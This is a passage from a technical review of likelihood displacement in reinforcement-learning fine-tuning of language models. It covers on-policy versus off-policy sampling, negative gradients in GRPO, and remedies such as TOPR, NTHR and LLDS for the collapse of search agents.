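The correction depends on the accuracy of the reward model. In PPO, this model is usually trained on the same fixed pairs that DPO uses, so probability can still move to a bad response if the reward model wrongly gives it a high score.

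### The controlled comparison by Tajwar and colleagues

Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects of on-policy sampling and the negative gradient by running different methods inside one generic training loop. They varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them, and how many gradient steps it took on each batch. If the batch is larger but each step uses the same number of responses, later steps train on older samples.

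| Method | Samples from the policy | Has a negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, IPO | No | Yes |
| Best-of-N and reward-weighted training, online | Yes | No |
| Supervised training on chosen responses | No | No |

Best-of-N training imitates the highest-scoring of several responses, and reward-weighted training imitates all of them with weights that grow with the reward.

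The tests used toy problems with ten-token responses, language-model tasks with a known reward based on length, and full preference datasets. One length task rewarded the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely produced, and another rewarded responses of about average length, which it produced very often.

PPO learned faster and reached better results with fresher samples when the reward was highest for short responses, but freshness hardly mattered when the reward was highest for responses of average length. PPO worked about as well with eight gradient steps on each sample as with one. Online best-of-N improved with a second step but did worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of sample reuse to its mechanism for ignoring samples that have become too off-policy.

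The negative gradient helped under similar conditions. With fixed data, DPO clearly outperformed supervised training on the chosen responses when the reward favoured short answers, but the two performed about equally well when it favoured answers of average length. In the toy problem, best-of-N performed nearly as well as IPO when an explicit penalty on rejected responses was added.

An on-policy version of DPO sampled responses from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model and applied DPO's loss to the resulting pairs. It beat both ordinary DPO and PPO on the tasks with unusual target lengths. A pairwise loss can therefore work well in on-policy training, and PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO can't come simply from avoiding such a loss.

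The log-probability curves complicate the explanation by off-policy data:

| Training run | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm | Fell | Fell |
| DPO, Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback | Rose | Fell |
| Supervised training on chosen responses, both settings | Rose | Rose |

The UltraFeedback responses came from other models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while the AlpacaFarm pairs apparently came from the Pythia model itself. So displacement occurred only with the pairs closer to the policy's own samples. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback responses differed more in meaning and that the larger model had enough capacity to separate them. In the toy problem, IPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. Off-policy data alone is evidently not enough to cause displacement,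 and similarity within pairs or interference between prompts may matter more.

None of these curves covers PPO. The team compared PPO with the other methods by reward, not by the log-probability of a fixed set of responses. Direct measurements of such log-probabilities are scarce, and there seems to be no published curve that tracks them for fixed chosen responses during PPO training of a language model.

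The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who state that RLHF and DPO both lower the probability of chosen and rejected responses. They argue that this is desirable when the model can generalise to a better response missing from the data. They illustrate this by tracking the chosen responses and such an unseen best response under online reinforcement learning and DPO, but they use a small synthetic problem with linear features, which is far from PPO on a language model. Yan and colleagues credit PPO's better results largely to avoiding DPO's problems, but their argument is about training the reward model and includes no measurement of the policy's probabilities.

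The claim that PPO causes less likelihood displacement rests mainly on theoretical arguments about sampling and on indirect comparisons. A single curve showing a drop in the probability of chosen responses would not refute it, because some of them must become less likely for the model to reach the optimum. A good test would also check whether the responses that became more likely had higher rewards.

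### Negative rewards on old samples

Experiments that keep the policy gradient and change only the age of the samples provide better evidence. They are also useful in practice, because even training described as on-policy tends to be slightly off-policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) attributes this to the unavoidable mismatch between the system that generates responses and the one that trains on them.

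Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per GSM8K question from Llama 3 8B, gave each a reward of +1 or −1, and trained the model on them for one pass without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's outputs had no readable answer. The model had generated all the solutions itself before training, so keeping the samples fixed while the policy changed was enough to cause the collapse, even without data from another source.

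The same experiments produced a form of displacement without preference pairs. When incorrect solutions heavily outnumbered correct ones, training lowered the probability of most solutions in the dataset, including the correct ones.

The standard correction for old samples is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$, the response's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. On average, this restores the on-policy gradient, including the push that fades as a response becomes less likely. But the weight is a product over all the response's tokens, so small changes compound in long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and one response can dominate the batch's update. In a test with 60% incorrect solutions and a much looser limit on gradient size, Le Roux and colleagues found that importance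 weighting raised the share of unreadable solutions from 12% to 31%.

The paper's own method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), keeps the weight of correct solutions at 1, so training can still recover them after they become improbable. Incorrect solutions get the importance weight, capped at 1. Multiplying that weight by the sampling frequency $\mu$ gives the smaller of $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$, so the expected downward push again fades with the response's current probability. TOPR remained stable on the same fixed data and beat PPO, DPO and plain REINFORCE. It also did much better than training on correct solutions alone, so the incorrect ones were useful once their influence could fade.

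Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, change only the baseline $V$ that the method subtracts from each reward. For one-token answers, their expected update is

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\big[\mu_i\,(r_i - V) - (V^\mu - V)\,\pi_i\big]$$

where $V^\mu$ is the average reward of the old samples. If the samples are on-policy, then $\mu = \pi$ and $V$ cancels. Off-policy, it decides the outcome:

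- With $V$ below the average, the last term takes most from the likeliest answers, which keeps any one answer from absorbing all the probability.
- With $V$ equal to the average, the last term vanishes and the logits move at a constant rate forever. The policy generally ends up with a single answer.
- With $V$ above the average, the last term changes sign and raises answers in proportion to their probability, as in the squeezing effect.

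The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1, sampling from a copy of the policy that they refreshed every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward, but training was stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower. For a prompt with as many correct as incorrect samples, lowering the baseline by 0.1 raises the weight on correct samples from 1 to 1.1 and reduces the weight on incorrect samples from 1 to 0.9. As with the update weights in a preference pair, a modest change in the balance between upward and downward pushes had a large effect.

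*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a small amount of supervised training on all the old samples, good and bad, which keeps the policy close to the one that produced them. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) applies the same idea to advantages normalised within a group of samples, as in GRPO.

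Arnal and colleagues recommend giving more weight to successes, whereas TOPR did best when only 10% to 20% of the effective weight went to correct solutions. TOPR can use many more incorrect solutions because it weakens the push on them as they become improbable. Arnal and colleagues' lower baseline has no such mechanism, so it has to limit the negative gradient from the start.

Including a KL penalty in the advantage can also stop the fall in likelihood. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) examine when the best policy is a stationary point of off-policy training, meaning that an average update leaves it unchanged. Without a KL penalty, this generally requires importance weights for whole responses, but with one it is enough to subtract the average penalised reward of the old samples. At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is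 the same for every response, so every advantage is zero whichever policy produced the samples. The push on a fixed bad response therefore stops at a finite log-probability.

The result does not guarantee that training reaches that policy. Cao and colleagues' performance guarantee for finite data requires old samples that cover every policy the model might learn. Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement, so the method can compete with any policy that the samples cover.

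## Falling probability of correct answers under GRPO

Most direct measurements of displacement in on-policy training come from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a close relative of PPO. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and it became a common way to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. GRPO penalises only answers that the policy has just sampled, so the penalty on a bad answer fades as that answer becomes rare. Even so, correct answers in a batch often gain very little probability from the update meant to reinforce them, and some lose probability.

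### A contrast between right and wrong answers

GRPO drops PPO's value model and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers, a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of an answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. GRPO then clips the update as PPO does.

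Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $q$ be the fraction of correct answers in the group. The advantage is then $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for each correct answer and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for each incorrect one. With eight answers per question, the values are:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
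| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove that with such rewards GRPO performs preference optimization between a group of correct answers and a group of incorrect ones. The resemblance to DPO is close. In every row of the table, the upward weights and the downward weights add up to the same total, $G\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the correct answers' log-probabilities and $\bar g_-$ that of the incorrect ones. Leaving out clipping and constant factors, one step changes the parameters by

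$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

This is DPO's update for a preference pair, with group averages in place of the two gradients. To first order, the average log-probability of the correct answers therefore changes in proportion to

$$\|\bar g_+\|^2 - \langle \bar g_+, \bar g_-\rangle$$

If the inner product is three quarters of the squared norm, the correct answers gain only a quarter as much probability as they would without the negative gradient. If the inner product is larger than the squared norm, they lose probability.

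### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues named this lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ to a question $x$ if the training objective improves but

$$\log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for some small constant $\epsilon \ge 0$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the condition is an actual fall. With a positive $\epsilon$ it also covers answers that gain a little, so a report of LLD doesn't by itself mean that anything became less likely. The definition doesn't fix $\epsilon$, which makes LLD a matter of degree.

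To measure how GRPO changes the probability of correct answers, the team sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each remaining question, they applied a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and reset the model. They tested two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest.

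The correct answers to a sizeable share of the questions lost probability in the DeepSeek model, and many correct answers gained only slightly in the Qwen models. The team then repeated the updates with the negative advantages set to zero. On the questions with the smallest gains, the correct answers now often gained several times as much, so the negative gradient caused most of the shortfall.

For some questions, the Qwen mathematics model's correct answers instead gained more probability with the negative gradient than without it. The first-order formula allows this when $\langle \bar g_+, \bar g_-\rangle$ is negative, because lowering the probability of wrong answers then raises that of correct ones.

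Resetting the model makes the cause easy to identify but leaves out much of what happens in real training. The team's larger training runs used 256 questions per batch, and the probability of a correct answer to any one question can also rise or fall because of updates for the others.

### Why nearly correct answers do the harm

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect answers that were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. An incorrect answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. In another case, the DeepSeek model reached the right answer, 770, but kept checking its work until it hit the length limit, and the checker marked the response wrong. Other answers were right but in the wrong format.

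GRPO penalises all the tokens of an incorrect answer equally. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the sampled answer contains a correct step, 5 · 4 = 20, followed by an error, 20 + 3 = 24. The update lowers the probability of "20" as well as "24".

Sampling a group of answers per question gives correct answers some protection, because a step penalized in an incorrect answer often also appears in correct ones, which raise its probability again. If a step appears after exactly the same text in several answers, the net push on its probability is proportional to the share of correct answers that contain it minus the share of incorrect answers that do. An opening that all the answers share gets no net push. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that training with one answer per question lacks this cancellation. To compensate, it can restrict the penalty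 on a failed answer to the tokens where the model was most uncertain.

As in a preference pair, the cancellation is only partial once the answers diverge. Deng and colleagues estimate what remains by comparing tokens across answers. For token $k$ of a correct answer and token $k'$ of an incorrect one, the harm from the penalty is

$$\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $h_k$ and $h_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the two tokens. The factor $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the inner product of the two prediction errors, each of which is the one-hot vector of the actual token minus the model's predicted probabilities. When the correct and incorrect answers use the same word in a similar context, both factors tend to be positive, and penalising the word in the incorrect answer lowers its probability in the correct one. Where the answers use different words, $\alpha_{k,k'}$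 is often negative, and the penalty tends to raise the probability of the correct answer's word. An incorrect answer that is nearly correct has many positions where the penalty lowers the correct answer's probability and few where it raises it.

The score for a whole question is the sum over all pairs of tokens minus the corresponding sum for the support that correct answers give each other. CHES scores a preference pair in a similar way. Deng and colleagues tested whether the question score could identify the ten questions with the smallest gains. It found five of the ten among 57 questions for the DeepSeek model and six of the ten among 47 for the Qwen mathematics model. A random choice would find about two in each case.

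However, gradient overlap doesn't fully predict whether a model will learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined hard problems that models failed to learn even though they sometimes solved them. At the start of training, the gradients of correct and incorrect answers were highly similar for all the hard problems, including those the model later learned. The paper concludes that cancellation between right and wrong answers can't explain the failures.

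### Penalising fewer tokens

Negative token hidden reward (NTHR), the remedy from Deng and colleagues, weakens the penalty on the tokens that do the most harm:

1. For each token of an incorrect answer, add up the harm term over all tokens of all the correct answers.
2. Compute the same kind of score for the tokens of each correct answer, average it over the answer, and take the lowest average as a threshold.
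3. Multiply the advantage of every incorrect-answer token above the threshold by a factor between 0 and 1.

In the primes example, the tokens with high scores included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs. The main experiments multiplied the penalty on high-scoring tokens by $2\,|0.5-q|$, which removes it when half the answers are correct and keeps three quarters of it when one in eight is correct. The calculation reuses embeddings that GRPO already computes, and took about 4% of the training time for the Qwen mathematics model.

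When the team repeated the one-update test with the factor set to zero, the probability of the correct answers rose more than under GRPO for every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less. This confirms that the score identifies the intended tokens, but a larger gain for the sampled answers matters only if the model also gets better at new problems.

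The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
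| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR scores higher than GRPO in every row, but the individual differences can depend on a few questions. In the first row, NTHR solved one more of the 30 AIME 2024 questions than GRPO, which accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8 points. In the last row, the whole gain comes from five more correct answers on AMC, a benchmark of 40 questions. The choice of factor also changed the average by more than NTHR's gain over GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a factor of $1-q$ raised the average to 42.66, while a factor of $q$ lowered it to 40.60, below plain GRPO.

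Removing the negative gradient altogether, by training only on the correct answers, made this model worse, with an average of 39.84. In the one-update test, the same change had helped the correct answers that gained least under GRPO. Applying the reduced penalty to every token of the incorrect answers, rather than to selected tokens, gave an average of 40.00. So most of the penalty on incorrect answers seems to be useful, even though it causes displacement as a side effect.

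Nearly correct answers may even be the most useful ones to penalise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and it trains a model to write plausible mistakes. This is compatible with the harm Deng and colleagues found, because although a near miss isolates the wrong step, GRPO penalises every step equally, including the correct ones. *ResRL* (2026) addresses the same problem by comparing the internal representations of wrong and correct answers and concentrating the penalty on the part they don't share.

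### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, sampling eight fresh answers per question and using only the correct ones in one run and only the incorrect ones in the other. They evaluated each model by Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

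| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Penalizing incorrect answers, without rewarding correct ones, raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did. In unlearning, a purely negative loss on a fixed dataset usually makes the model produce gibberish. Here the model is trained on its own current mistakes, so it is no longer penalized for a mistake once it stops making it.

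The squeezing effect, which favours paraphrases in unlearning, helps in this setting. When a model is good at mathematics, many of the answers it is already likely to give are correct.

It should therefore help less when the model's other likely answers are also wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared the two kinds of training across domains and found this pattern. Both worked where the model was already strong, but training on correct answers was consistently better on logical reasoning tasks where the model was weak.

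Training on correct answers alone made the model's answers less varied. It lowered Pass@256 on MATH by almost six points, and Zhu and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, dropped quickly. Training Qwen3-4B this way did not improve it, while GRPO and training on incorrect answers both raised its Pass@1 on MATH to about 94.

These differences are surprising because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, which doesn't change the average policy gradient on fresh samples. With unlimited samples and one step per batch, training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones would give the same update, if both counted every token equally. The differences must come from departures from these conditions, such as sampling only eight answers per question and taking several gradient steps on each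 batch. With few samples, training on correct answers raises the probability of those that were sampled and lowers the probability of other correct answers.

The same reasoning changes the interpretation of LLD. On average over fresh samples, GRPO and training on positives alone move the policy in the same direction for a given question. Correct answers gained more probability without a negative gradient, but much of that extra gain was therefore specific to the sampled answers and may not have made the model more likely to answer correctly. This fits the lower benchmark average for training on positives alone.

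Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of small gains in the likelihood of correct answers in *Token Hidden Reward*. They extended the NTHR score to the tokens of correct answers and found that a small minority of tokens accounted for most of the effect on this likelihood. Giving more weight in training to tokens that raise it improved accuracy under greedy decoding. Giving more weight to tokens that lower it improved Pass@k instead, because more probability remained for other solutions. Whether a small gain is a fault therefore depends on whether the developer wants one reliable answer or many different attempts.

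Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones together, but with the weight on correct answers multiplied by 0.1. The model matched PPO's Pass@1 on MATH and nearly matched the original model's Pass@256. Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite for old samples, giving successes more weight, because a penalty on old samples doesn't fade by itself.

Models can also learn from incorrect answers. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model did far better on AIME 2024 than the standard instruction-tuned version, and only 5 to 10% worse across benchmarks than a model trained on correct solutions. The solutions came from a public set of reasoning data, so part of the benefit may come from learning to write long solutions and check them. Still, the result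 shows how much sound reasoning GRPO discourages when it penalises a whole incorrect answer.

### The collapse of search agents

In single-answer mathematics, LLD mostly slows learning. It may do much more damage in agents, models that take several actions in a row. *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer factual questions by writing search queries, reading passages from Wikipedia and searching again if necessary. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. GRPO training of such agents often collapses, with the reward suddenly dropping to zero.

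The team tracked the log-probability of correct responses over a training run and divided it into three phases:

- At first, the log-probability hardly changed while the reward rose.
- From about step 60 to step 120, it drifted steadily downward. The reward was still rising, though slowly.
- After about step 120, it fell sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward began to fall too. Training then collapsed.

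These curves are weaker evidence of displacement than they seem. They probably follow newly sampled responses at each step. If so, they measure something close to the policy's negative entropy, which equals the average log-probability of its own samples, and they would fall whenever the policy became less certain, for whatever reason. Entropy reportedly rose slowly and then rapidly before the collapse, but this may be largely the same observation.

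A better test compares the same responses before and after an update. The team took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from different stages of training and repeated the one-update experiment on questions from the start of the training set. At step 50, the correct responses to most questions lost little or no probability. By step 140, the correct responses to more than half of the questions lost a substantial amount. Displacement in the strict sense, with $\epsilon = 0$, was widespread late in training. Because the effect was mild early on, it could be a result of the growing instability as well as a cause of it.

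Search agents are especially prone to this problem because correct and incorrect attempts often begin with nearly identical actions. In one example, two attempts to find out who won the 2015 final of Australia's National Rugby League used equivalent queries and retrieved the same article. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which didn't exactly match the expected answer. GRPO penalised the correct search in the second attempt as heavily as the truncated name.

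Unlikely wrong responses also lower the likelihood of correct ones. In another attempt, the model wrote a long passage of nonsense before searching and then answered incorrectly. The model's prediction errors are large on such text, and each token adds to the downward push. Deng and colleagues describe a spiral in which falling likelihoods produce more such responses, which lower the likelihood of correct responses further.

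### LLDS and what its success shows

The proposed remedy, LLDS, penalises falls in likelihood directly. For each action, such as a search query with the reasoning before it, let $\Delta_k$ be the log-probability of token $k$ under the policy that sampled it minus its current log-probability. A positive value means that the token has become less likely. LLDS adds to the GRPO loss a multiple of

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\;\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

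The first factor turns on the penalty only if the action as a whole has become less likely, and the second counts only the tokens that lost probability. The penalty applies to responses with an advantage of zero or more, so it doesn't protect wrong responses that GRPO is meant to suppress.

Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen models, and LLDS prevented this each time. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, though, a penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while training remained stable with a weight of 0.2.

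The next table gives the fraction of exactly matching answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The relative gains over GRPO range from 15% to 37%. A variant that protects the final answer less strongly, to encourage more searching, raised the 3B base model's score to 0.440. The GRPO figures come from the original Search-R1 experiments and use the best checkpoint before the collapse, so scores from after the collapse don't inflate the gains. Much of the benefit probably comes from being able to train for longer.

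LLDS also resembles a general constraint on policy change. Each batch of 512 questions was split into two halves for training. If training went through each batch once, the policy at the first update was the same one that had sampled the responses, so every $\Delta_k$ was zero and the penalty had no effect. The penalty could act only at the second update, on responses that had lost probability because of the first. LLD describes this kind of side effect, but any other cause of rapid drift would trigger the same penalty. The success of LLDS therefore shows that preventing the falls is enough to stabilise training, but doesn't establish what caused them.

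### Other explanations and the comparison with PPO

Deng and colleagues discuss two other explanations for the collapse. Xue and colleagues, who developed a related system called SimpleTIR, attribute it to unlikely wrong responses that produce extremely large importance weights. PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO shares, leaves large weights unclipped when the advantage is negative, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets ten times the usual penalty.

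Liu and colleagues instead blame the mismatch between the fast inference engine that generates responses and the program that trains on them, which makes even newly generated responses slightly off-policy.

Deng and colleagues object that neither explanation accounts for why Search-R1's developers found PPO more stable than GRPO in comparable training. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since PPO uses the same clipping rule and can use the same inference engine. But GRPO might be more sensitive to the same disturbance. It also tends to learn faster, so it could reach the unstable stage sooner.

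LLD may explain the difference. PPO's value model can estimate the chance of success partway through a response. That estimate is high after a good search, so PPO can, depending on its settings, put most of the penalty for a wrong answer on the tokens that follow. GRPO penalizes all the tokens equally. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team didn't measure the log-probability of correct responses under PPO. PPO's greater stability also didn't make it clearly better. In the table above, GRPO's best checkpoint beats PPO for three of the four models, although PPO is well ahead for the 7B base model.

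The explanations also overlap. Xue and colleagues' account and the theory of LLD both involve unlikely wrong responses, and a software mismatch could produce the early drift that LLD then amplifies. An experiment that removed only the mismatch would help to separate the explanations.

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, a different research group, Li, Im and Li (2026), trained agents with GRPO and a related algorithm on simulated household tasks, online shopping and search. The average log-probability of correct attempts again fell and entropy rose sharply, but then both often recovered, and the cycle repeated. The paper attributes this cycle to changes in the same overlap of gradients. As the policy improves, its attempts become more alike, so penalties on wrong attempts also make correct ones less likely. The policy then becomes less certain and its attempts more varied, which reduces the overlap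 and lets the probability of correct attempts recover.

Just before one of these surges, wrong attempts interfered more strongly with the rest of their group than they did afterwards. Li and colleagues then added a loss that pushes the internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts apart. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B by about three percentage points on both the household and the shopping tasks. With the added loss, a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to zero under GRPO could train again and reached almost 80%. These results independently support the role of similarity in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small compared with those that leading companies train.
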